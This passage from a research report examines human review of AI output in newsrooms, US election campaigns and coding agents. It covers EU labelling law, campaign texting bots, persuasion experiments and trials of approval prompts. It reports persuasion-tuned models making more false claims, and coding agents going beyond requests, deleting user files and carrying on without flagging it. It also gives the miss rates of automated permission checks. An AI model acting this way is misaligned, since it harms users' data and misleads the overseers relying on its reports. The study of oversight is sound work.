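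Records of how journalists use AI text avoid some of the problems with surveys. In 2024, Brigham and colleagues searched a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and found some in which journalists at two news organisations had asked for articles. The median similarity between ChatGPT's text and the published articles was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same words in the same order. The journalists had evidently kept much of the AI's wording. But the score measures editing, not verification, because a journalist who checked every fact and found nothing wrong would also leave the text alone. Two organisations are also too few to represent the industry.

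The journalists behind the published errors gave different reasons for not checking. Buscaglia described demands for more content than he could write, and Edwards described illness and haste. Vandermeersch said he had worked from the AI summaries "trusting they were accurate". All three were explaining themselves after the fact and had reputations to protect, but the range of reasons suggests that longer deadlines would have prevented only some of the errors. As with trading errors, the public rarely hears about the mistakes that newsroom checks catch.

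### Article 50(4) and the meaning of review

EU law gives publishers a reason to have a person review AI-written text. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that it did so. There is an exemption if both of these conditions hold:

- the text has undergone "human review or editorial control";
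- a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but not this one. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms.

The Act does not define human review or editorial control, or set a minimum time or depth for either. The European Media Freedom Act, a separate EU law, defines editorial responsibility as effective control over what a media service selects and how it organises it. If regulators use that definition, a publisher can be responsible for an article that nobody there has compared with its sources. Because the Act's wording is "human review or editorial control", a publisher could also argue that choosing which AI articles to run is editorial control, even if nobody read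 them closely.

If the rule applied to them, Politico's live summaries would need a label because no human edited them, unless general control of the homepage was enough for the exemption. The Sacramento Bee's rewrite probably wouldn't need one, because its reporters read it first, although it contained an error, according to CJR. The exemption depends on whether someone reviewed the text, even if they missed errors. This is defensible, since no newsroom catches every error and human-written articles need no label either. But it means readers can't treat a missing label as a sign of accuracy.

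A written policy should not be enough by itself to qualify for the labelling exemption. In May 2025, the Danish newspaper Politiken published an AI-generated fact box about an author that contained errors about his books and prizes. Politiken said in its correction, which Tobitt quotes, that its procedures always require human control and approval, but that in this case the control "was not carried out properly". The exemption covers content that "has undergone" review, so a publisher in that position would presumably have needed a label, whatever its procedures required. But it might learn of the lapse only when a reader complained about the errors.

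Regulators will therefore need some evidence that a review happened. In December 2025, the first draft of a voluntary EU code of practice on labelling proposed that publishers who use the exemption keep records that include who holds editorial responsibility, what measures and staff they assigned to review, and when someone approved the final version. Regulators could use these records to identify a publisher that had no reviewer, but not to tell an editor who called the people quoted from one who approved 52 articles in a day.

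A publisher's own statement that it reviewed its content is even weaker evidence. In 2025, the Belgian broadcaster VRT found that Ventures Media, which publishes Elle and Marie Claire in Belgium, was running AI-generated articles under the names of invented journalists. An executive told VRT that the articles were part of a test and "have not been editorially reviewed". After VRT's enquiries, the publisher added a notice saying its editorial team had reviewed and edited the AI content. The team may have reviewed the articles by then, but readers could not check.

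## What is known about review in political campaigns

Parts of the hypothetical campaign's pipeline were on sale by the 2026 US midterm elections. In the spring, Anchor Change, Katie Harbath's newsletter on technology and politics, described a new product that follows news and social media in a district and helps staff draft responses "timed to the moment". It also described an AI agent, then in development, that turns a canvasser's voice memo into a follow-up text in the candidate's voice and leaves it unsent in the texting software. Presumably someone still has to send it. There are good data on AI-generated advertisements and some on how many consultants use AI, but very little on what that person does before sending the text.

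### One tracker, several totals

News reports in October 2026 gave two figures for spending on AI-generated political ads, $80 million and $137 million. Both came from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks US political advertising, and they differ because the counts stopped at different dates.

The Wesleyan Media Project reported at least $80 million of spending on AI-generated political ads in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), dated 4 September. Two of the project's directors, Franz and Ridout (2026), gave the same total on 6 October in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*. The project's next count ran to 11 October and reached $137 million, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. After the election, Deck (2026) reported $187 million in *Political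 campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* without naming who had counted. That total probably comes from the same project, because Deck calls it more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and the project had found less than $50,000 in 2024.

| Date of count | Ads | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
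| 11 October | 220 | $137 million |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million |

The project counts an ad if it carries an AI disclaimer, if news media or the tracking company AdImpact have reported AI content in it, or if the project's coders suspect AI and the team agrees. The spending figures are AdImpact's estimates for each ad on broadcast television, streaming television and digital platforms. Some of the rise between September and October may therefore come from sponsors running older ads more often, or from the team finding ads it had missed.

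An ad with an AI-generated handshake counts the same as one with a fabricated speech. An ad scripted by a chatbot usually isn't counted, because nothing on the screen shows that AI was used. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, co-director Michael Franz says the team catches obvious deepfakes but misses "less obvious uses of AI".

The $187 million spent on the identified ads was less than 3% of campaign ad spending. AdImpact estimated total spending at more than $10 billion in late October (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*), and the Wesleyan Media Project's own total had passed $7 billion by then (*Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska*, 2026). Republican sponsors accounted for 81% of the ads in the October count and Democrats for 12% (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers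 Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*).

Only 27% of those 220 ads disclosed that they used AI. The true share is probably lower, because the team finds AI ads partly by searching for disclaimers. It is almost certain to list an ad that has a disclaimer, but it finds one without a disclaimer only if the ad looks artificial or a reporter notices it.

### Ads that staff can watch first

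A campaign can watch a 30-second ad as often as it likes before release. With 220 ads spread over many sponsors and a whole election cycle, review capacity shouldn't be a problem, but it could be for a campaign that generated hundreds of small variations for social media.

Human approval protects voters only from mistakes that the campaign itself wants to avoid, and the best-known disputes over AI ads in 2026 weren't about errors that a tired reviewer missed. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, rewrites the Book of Genesis. Dale Leal says the ad quotes remarks Talarico really made and puts them in an implausible setting, while Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. Talarico called it lying. Paxton's staff surely knew what was in the ad, which included a notice about AI 20 seconds in, so more time to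 review it would probably have changed nothing.

### Conversations that nobody can approve in advance

Campaigns can't review an AI system's replies in advance when it answers voters live, because the replies don't exist until a voter writes or speaks. Convos, a company that sells AI texting to campaigns, messaged more than a million voters for a Democratic-aligned group in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, according to Deseret News (2026). The messages led to over 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. Another vendor, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms*, 2026).

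Staff can check the opening text, because the same one goes to thousands of people. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a human writes and sends it in almost all cases, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. At Convos, however, the agent itself sends the "starter texts", according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*.

Convos's chief executive, Tom Carroll, promises replies within 30 seconds. If a proper check takes four minutes, as in the campaign example, no number of reviewers could approve replies that fast, because each check would still take four minutes. A campaign could have someone glance at every reply or make voters wait, though the delay would remove much of the reason for buying the system. Otherwise, it has at most a human on the loop.

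Campaigns tried live chat and voice systems before they adopted AI texting on this scale. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) describes how three presidential candidates used chatbot versions of themselves for the 2024 election. Shamaine Daniels, a candidate in Pennsylvania, used an AI caller named Ashley. Persuasive phone agents were still "on the horizon" for Republicans in April 2026, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026).

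### What a campaign can check instead

A campaign can still review the bot's instructions, the claims it may make, its answers in test conversations and the logs of real ones.

The instructions specify whom the bot represents, what it should do when a voter asks about something else, and when it should hand the conversation to a person. They may be only a few pages long, so a careful reader can finish them in an afternoon. But a language model doesn't follow instructions as reliably as ordinary software follows code, so a reviewer who approves an instruction not to guess still may not know how often the bot will guess.

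A list of permitted claims makes better use of a reviewer's time. Suppose a campaign wants its bot to discuss an opponent's interview about a fuel subsidy. A staff member listens to the recording once and approves the statement that the opponent promised to "look again" at the subsidy. That four-minute check then covers every conversation in which the bot uses the statement. But a farmer may ask whether his diesel will cost more. If the list has no answer, the bot must say so, refer him to a person or improvise. The campaign can rule out improvisation by letting the bot choose only from finished answers, but it then loses the personal conversation it was paying for.

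Convos prepares the agent using candidate biographies, policies and event details from its clients. In Wisconsin, these included the candidate's voting history. The documents give the agent accurate information to use, but they don't by themselves prevent it from making claims that aren't in them.

Test conversations show what the bot does with its instructions. If 1% of its conversations contained a false claim, a campaign that ran 300 independent tests would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none. At Wisconsin's volume, that 1% would be 100 voters. The tests also need to resemble what voters ask. When the Associated Press tested Ashley in 2023, the bot answered accurately about Daniels's positions but gave false information in an off-topic conversation. The explanation reported by iNFOnews was that the team had tested Ashley far more on politics than on subjects such as food. Some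 voters will also try to provoke the bot. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, a progressive texting company, told NPR that people can lead chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things", which is worse when the bot speaks in the candidate's voice.

Logs record what voters received. Wisconsin's 10,000 conversations in three weeks come to about 480 a day. Reading them all at four minutes each would take 32 hours a day, or four full-time staff, and long conversations would take more time. If 1% of conversations contained a false claim and the reader recognised every one they saw, a campaign that read a random 25 conversations a day would have a 22% chance of finding a false claim on any given day. Finding the first would take four or five days on average, and by then more than 20 voters would have received one.

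The campaign could do better by searching the logs for risky subjects. A wrong polling date is easy for software to find and urgent to correct. An error in a text is easier to correct than one on television, because the campaign knows which voters received it and can send them a correction. But the campaign can't rely on outsiders to find a false statement in a private conversation.

### What the surveys reveal about practice

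None of this shows that campaigns make these checks. The American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 213 members in March 2026 and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026). Of those surveyed, 83% used AI for work at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier. About two thirds said they had encountered problems with accuracy or reliability, more than reported any other problem. Only 13% actively used AI agents, though another 26% had experimented with them.

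Harbath and three other newsletter writers and consultants surveyed 68 campaign professionals in May. Of these, 59% used AI to draft copy and 53% used it to make material for ads, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*. Only 18%, or about 12 people, used chatbots or automated replies to voters. A third said they had no AI policy, meaning no written rules on approved tools, data or who must approve what.

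Campaigns without a policy may still review their drafts. On a small campaign, the manager may read everything out of habit. Harbath points out that campaigns often start quickly, close after the election and lack written policies on many other subjects too. Staff may also ignore a policy that does exist. The survey was online and its 68 respondents chose to take it, so the true figure could be well above or below a third.

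Usage rates and complaints about accuracy can't show how review works. To learn that, researchers would have to ask who reads a draft, how long they spend, how many they reject and how many errors they find later. If two thirds of consultants have encountered inaccurate output, many of them must have checked at least some of it, but they may have caught most of the errors or only the obvious ones.

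Some people in the industry describe how review should work, but they offer recommendations and promises rather than measurements. Fleming's *Sample AI Use Policy* offers campaigns model wording for a rule that humans review "all AI output for accuracy". A campaign with a live texting bot could review the messages only after voters had read them. In Ash Center's *AI on the Ballot*, a representative of Quiller, which makes an AI writing tool for campaigns, calls a human in the loop "absolutely essential" before AI contacts voters directly.

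Contracts between campaigns and vendors would show who has to test a bot, who reads its logs and who decides to switch it off, but these contracts are private. Vendors told NPR that their clients are reluctant even to say publicly that they use AI texting. The vendors do publicise how fast their bots reply and how many conversations they hold, which helps sell the bots. *AI and the Future of American Politics* (Schneier on Security, 2025) predicted that the public might not learn about the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms until 2027 or later.

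There is too little evidence on review in campaigns to estimate how often staff miss errors in AI drafts, or even how many campaigns running live bots read the bots' logs.

### More persuasive, less accurate

There is much better evidence about what a reviewer would find in those logs. In December 2025, two research teams published large experiments in which people discussed politics with AI systems that tried to persuade them.

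Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK in *Science*. The researchers used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. They compared agreement with those positions among people who had talked with a model and people who had not. They then used an AI system to check the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person made much less difference. The most effective instruction told the model to supply a lot of facts and evidence, but it also reduced accuracy. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

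The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the settings that made a model most persuasive.

| | Average setting | Most persuasive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in agreement, in percentage points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average setting and seven in the most persuasive one. If each claim takes a minute to check, the review time per conversation rises from under six minutes to more than 22. This quadruples L in the capacity inequality, while V, the number of conversations, stays the same. The reviewer would also have to avoid being persuaded by the arguments herself, and explanations written for reviewers can create the same problem.

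Telling a model to use made-up information did not make it significantly more persuasive than telling it to use facts, so falsehood doesn't seem to be what persuades people. The false claims probably arise because a model under pressure to produce many facts runs out of ones it knows well. A campaign might therefore keep much of the persuasive effect by giving the model enough verified facts, though the experiments did not test a bot restricted to an approved list.

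Hause Lin and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, tested how conversations with an AI about candidates affected voters' views before three national elections. Participants knew it was an AI, and it argued for one of the two leading candidates. The experiments had 2,306 participants in the United States, 1,530 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland. In the US, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the model moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

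These models also relied mainly on facts and evidence, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. In all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the other side. A vendor that has tested its bot for one candidate should therefore not assume the same error rate for another.

A campaign can end up spreading false claims without intending to. Suppose it tests several versions of its bot and keeps the one that wins the most support. It can measure support from voters' answers the same evening, but checking accuracy takes hours of reading. If the more persuasive version is also less accurate, the campaign will tend to choose it without noticing why it works. Consultants seem comfortable with this kind of optimisation in advertising. In the AAPC survey, 80% considered it ethical to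 use AI to find out which digital ads were most persuasive or raised the most money.

### Whether real voters would respond the same way

These effects would probably be smaller in an election. The participants were paid and had agreed to a conversation, while a voter can simply delete a text. In Wisconsin, about 1% of voters who received a text had a conversation. Even if each of them had moved by 10 points, the average across everyone contacted would be a tenth of a point. Those who replied may also have been mostly existing supporters or people who enjoy arguing with a bot.

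Earlier research on campaigns supports this doubt. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how people voted in US general elections. Persuasion also fades over time. Hackenburg's team contacted some participants a month later and found that around 40% of the original effect remained. That is a lot for a single conversation, but a campaign that texts voters in September would lose much of the benefit by November.

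Zhongren Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a campaign could persuade a voter with a chatbot for $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with about $100 using conventional methods. They thought conventional methods were easier to expand, because few people would choose to talk to the chatbot.

This debate has limited bearing on review. If the bot tells a pensioner the wrong date for an election, the campaign has made a mistake whether or not it changed her opinion of the candidate. Low response rates reduce the number of conversations to check, but not the number of errors in each one. A better reason for optimism is that a campaign bot that mostly answers questions using the candidate's own documents may make fewer claims, and get more of them right, than the researchers' models, which were used to persuade people on hundreds of issues. Measuring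 this would take a sample of real campaign logs.

### Labels and outside checks

US laws on AI in campaigns mostly require disclosure rather than review of the output. No federal rule requires an AI disclaimer on political ads, but Greenwood reports that 30 states require some form of one. These laws add a small step before release, because somebody has to find out whether the ad contains AI content and add the notice. That person can do this without checking whether anything in the ad is true. Most of the consultants in the AAPC survey had heard of state disclosure laws or proposals, but few said they had significantly changed their approach because of them.

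Some states go further and ban certain deceptive content. According to KEYT, a 2019 Texas law made it a crime to create and publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to deceive and to harm a candidate or influence the result. The law gives campaigns a reason to have a lawyer review their ads, but because it covers video, it does little to prevent false statements in text messages.

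For live conversations, California and North Dakota require campaigns to say in the first message that the voter is talking to a virtual assistant. The rule is easy to follow at any volume because staff can write the notice once and software can insert it every time. The voter still has to judge the rest of the conversation. Lin's participants also knew they were talking to an AI, and it still shifted their views.

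Harbath argues that saying a campaign used AI is "the equivalent of 'computers were involved'". She recommends that campaigns publish a policy describing which tasks AI performs, how humans review its work and what they have decided not to automate. A journalist could at least compare such a policy with what the campaign did. Among the professionals she surveyed who used AI for material that voters see, only 12% always disclosed it.

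Outside companies provide few checks before release. US broadcasters generally may not censor a candidate's own ads, even if they contain false claims, though they can refuse ads from outside groups. Meta and X label some AI-generated content but have replaced professional fact-checking with notes from users, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. These notes often appear late, and users can't add them to private text messages.

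The company that supplies an AI model can cut off a campaign's access to it. OpenAI suspended the chatbots of Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. before the 2024 election, but Jackson and Harper report that Kennedy's chatbot returned after switching to another provider.

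## How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents are AI agents that write and change software. There are much better records of how people supervise them than of what campaign staff do with AI drafts, which outsiders can rarely see. By default, many coding agents ask the developer for permission before editing a file or running a command. This can happen dozens or hundreds of times a day, and the software records each answer. One usage analysis by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, covered about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

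The developer's task is also unusually well defined. The agent shows a command and waits for him to approve or reject it. He is formally in the loop for every action he is asked about, but the record doesn't show whether he read the command. To check, somebody has to insert a command that no careful reader would approve.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial with 1,053 professional testers. A research vendor recruited and paid the testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

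The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, which allows or blocks commands without asking the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers blocked.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
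| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the check missed, and about 15% of those it caught. If the testers and the check had failed independently, testers would have caught around 16 of the 116, so the commands the check missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. Together, the testers and the check would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the check alone.

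Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group. If every tester was in one of the two, the later group would have had roughly 300, too many for chance to explain the drop.

Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers in the two groups may also have differed from the start. Testers who approve everything at a glance get through more prompts, so they are more likely to have already answered 50 when the dangerous one appears.

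Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They caught only about 17% at that stage, which is below the 20% minimum that Turan assumed for an exhausted reviewer.

### How far to trust the trial

Anthropic published these results in its announcement that it was making the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. It also reported there that business customers who use the check produce about 25% more code changes. Anthropic was comparing people with its own product, so it had a commercial interest in a poor result for human review.

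The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read a command before approving it than a developer whose own files are at risk. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, but this seems unlikely to make up for the difference.

Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% could mean either that about one tester in seven reads everything or that every tester notices about one dangerous command in seven. In the first case, an employer should look for the careful people. In the second case, another reviewer would help, because two people who each independently caught 13.6% would together catch about 25%.

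The trial gives no figure for harmless commands that people or the check blocked. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, reports that the check wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real work. The check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 11% of the planted commands. The post warns that the check is no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and the August announcement still recommends that people review such changes themselves.

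In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after the announcement, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepted the main finding. Willison wrote that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't make them safe, but noted that the check would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and cautious users may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. Also, if the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in the automated sessions, the share with serious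 harm would be lower there even if the check prevented nothing.

### When bad actions are common

Human approval did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions involving things like email, purchases and files. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and another had an AI model review them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

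The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, judging by the published counts. People who decided on every action blocked about 60%, and the AI reviewer blocked about 54%. The difference between 60% and 54% is small enough to be chance, but people clearly did far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's trial.

Seven of the 18 actions were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many routine ones, so the low-prevalence effect would predict a difference in this direction. Yan's participants also answered at most 18 prompts, which described the actions in plain language. It may be easier to see that an agent is spending money without permission than to see what a line of code would do. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which of these differences mattered most.

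Participants set 140 standing rules but chose "ask" for 114 of them, so they still had to make most decisions at the moment of action, when they could be tired, instead of in advance while fresh. In that group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 of them because a person had approved them.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click reflexively, which may be true, but the approval rate isn't enough to establish it.

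Two developers can approve the same share of prompts but stop very different numbers of dangerous commands. Suppose each receives 1,000 prompts, ten of them for dangerous commands, and approves 97%. One developer reads every prompt and rejects nine of the dangerous commands, along with 21 harmless ones that she would rather do another way. The other rejects 30 prompts at random without reading any, so he stops an average of 0.3 dangerous commands.

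Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. The earlier Anthropic post reported a rate of 93%, so the share of prompts that users reject appears to have fallen by more than half. Users may have stopped reading the prompts, or the agent may have proposed fewer things worth rejecting.

A comparison within the same product is more informative. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, 13 times the rate for prompts, so they evidently don't click "yes" to everything. This doesn't mean that they pay 13 times as much attention to plans, because a plan gives people much more to disagree with than a single command does, and rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a different approach.

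The 3% rejection rate helps interpret the trial. If the testers also rejected about 3% of harmless prompts, they were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones by the time they were blocking 5% of the dangerous ones.

The 97% also excludes every action taken without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Many of the least patient users therefore contribute few prompts to the figure.

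Some skimming is sensible. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes ten seconds, a developer who never missed anything would spend about 2.8 hours reading for each dangerous command she stopped. That time is well spent if the agent can reach a company's customer database, but not if it is working on a copy of a hobby project. However, a developer who learns to skim on the hobby project may keep skimming at work, much as Swaroop's volunteers kept working fast after the timer had gone.

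### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn is a stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

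Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, users move from being in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience.

Anthropic acknowledges two other explanations that could account for part of the pattern. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and new users started with manual approval because it was the default. A third possibility is that the heaviest users were different from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February 2026 must have averaged about five sessions a day.

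People seem to have interrupted agents mostly to steer them. Anthropic's own model classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Interrupting works well when an agent is spending ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, but it is little use against a command that deletes a folder in under a second. A developer who switches from approving actions to watching them keeps much of the control over the direction of the work but loses most of the protection against sudden, irreversible damage. Such damage seems to be possible only rarely. About 0.8% of actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.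 At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones.

People were also less involved in more complex tasks. Some human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

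### What developers say they check

Researchers can use surveys to learn how carefully people read permission requests, which usage records don't show. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to approve requests constantly defeats the point of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

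About 77% of respondents also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. Varying their attention this way could let people approve routine prompts without reading them and still catch most of the dangerous ones, but the trial gives reason to doubt that they do it reliably. Most testers approved a clearly dangerous command that should have drawn their attention. Developers may overestimate their own vigilance, or the testers may have cared less about the systems in the trial than people do about their own.

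Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters because some harmful actions leave no trace in the code. For example, a developer can read every line of a finished program without learning that the agent also opened a file of passwords.

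Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It fits the earlier experiments in which people who had been warned about AI errors still followed many of them, though it probably doesn't mean that hearing about accidents makes people careless.

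Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, less often approved actions without scrutiny in four of the seven categories, including destructive commands. These developers may just be more careful people, though a diff also gives a reviewer something concrete to look at.

In the same survey, 83% of respondents said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. About 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

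### Shortcuts in reviewing finished work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found four kinds of supervision. Developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They talked most about reviewing. They rarely watched the agent, and when they did, they mostly glanced at its account of what it was doing.

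The researchers suggest that watching seemed unnecessary to these developers because they had divided their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. In the later surveys, 57% of Wu's respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 69% of Salerno's said they interrupted or redirected it. Agents were taking on longer tasks by then, and the survey answers don't show how often people watched. Even the experienced users in Anthropic's data interrupted only about 9% of turns.

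When reviewing finished work, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done;
- treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct;
- skimming outputs and summaries for anything odd;
- trusting the agent in areas they didn't know well.

The first two shortcuts save a lot of time and can work well, but each replaces one check with another that somebody still has to get right. The agent can depart from a sound plan. Tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for, and some developers had the agent write the tests too. The last shortcut is the riskiest because developers rely most on the agent where they are least able to notice its mistakes. One developer had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit".

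One developer said he read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that would never reach customers. Developers also had to review the code again after each correction, since an agent asked to fix one thing might change several others. This raises L in the capacity inequality, because a change that takes three rounds can need three reviews.

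Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the developers had generous resources. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to a volume of work that nobody could examine in full.

### What happened when agents did damage

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. It classifies 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of a possible attack and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. One agent deleted files when the user had asked it to archive them. Another deleted 90% of a project after the user had turned off deletion protection so that it could clear up duplicates.

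User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not contain enough information for a sound decision, and a few reports involved both problems. The first problem was more common, which supports the idea that fatigue does much of its harm by leading people to turn the prompts off.

The 31 uninformative prompts are a different problem, because reading them more slowly wouldn't help. A prompt to run a setup script may show only the script's name, while the consequences depend on what the script contains. The developer would have to open the script, which could take minutes, and couldn't do that for hundreds of prompts a day. Listing the files that a command would change in the prompt could make the check much quicker, like the link to the recording in the campaign example.

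Users could not fully recover their data in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent continued without flagging the problem.

Like the trading investigations, these reports can't show how often people stopped a harmful command in time. They also understate harm that users never noticed. Zhong and colleagues do not blame the 105 cases on users alone, because the model or the surrounding software contributed to many of them.

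### Twice the code and no more reversals

The best long-term study of a single company found no clear sign of the drop in software quality that one would expect from such loose supervision of coding agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, followed 802 developers and about 196,000 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026 at the firm that ordered its developers to double their output. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, yet the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly.

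Human review became much thinner over the same period.

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages don't show that the amount of human review rose. The whole firm made about 310 changes after for every 100 before, so the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65. The number that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

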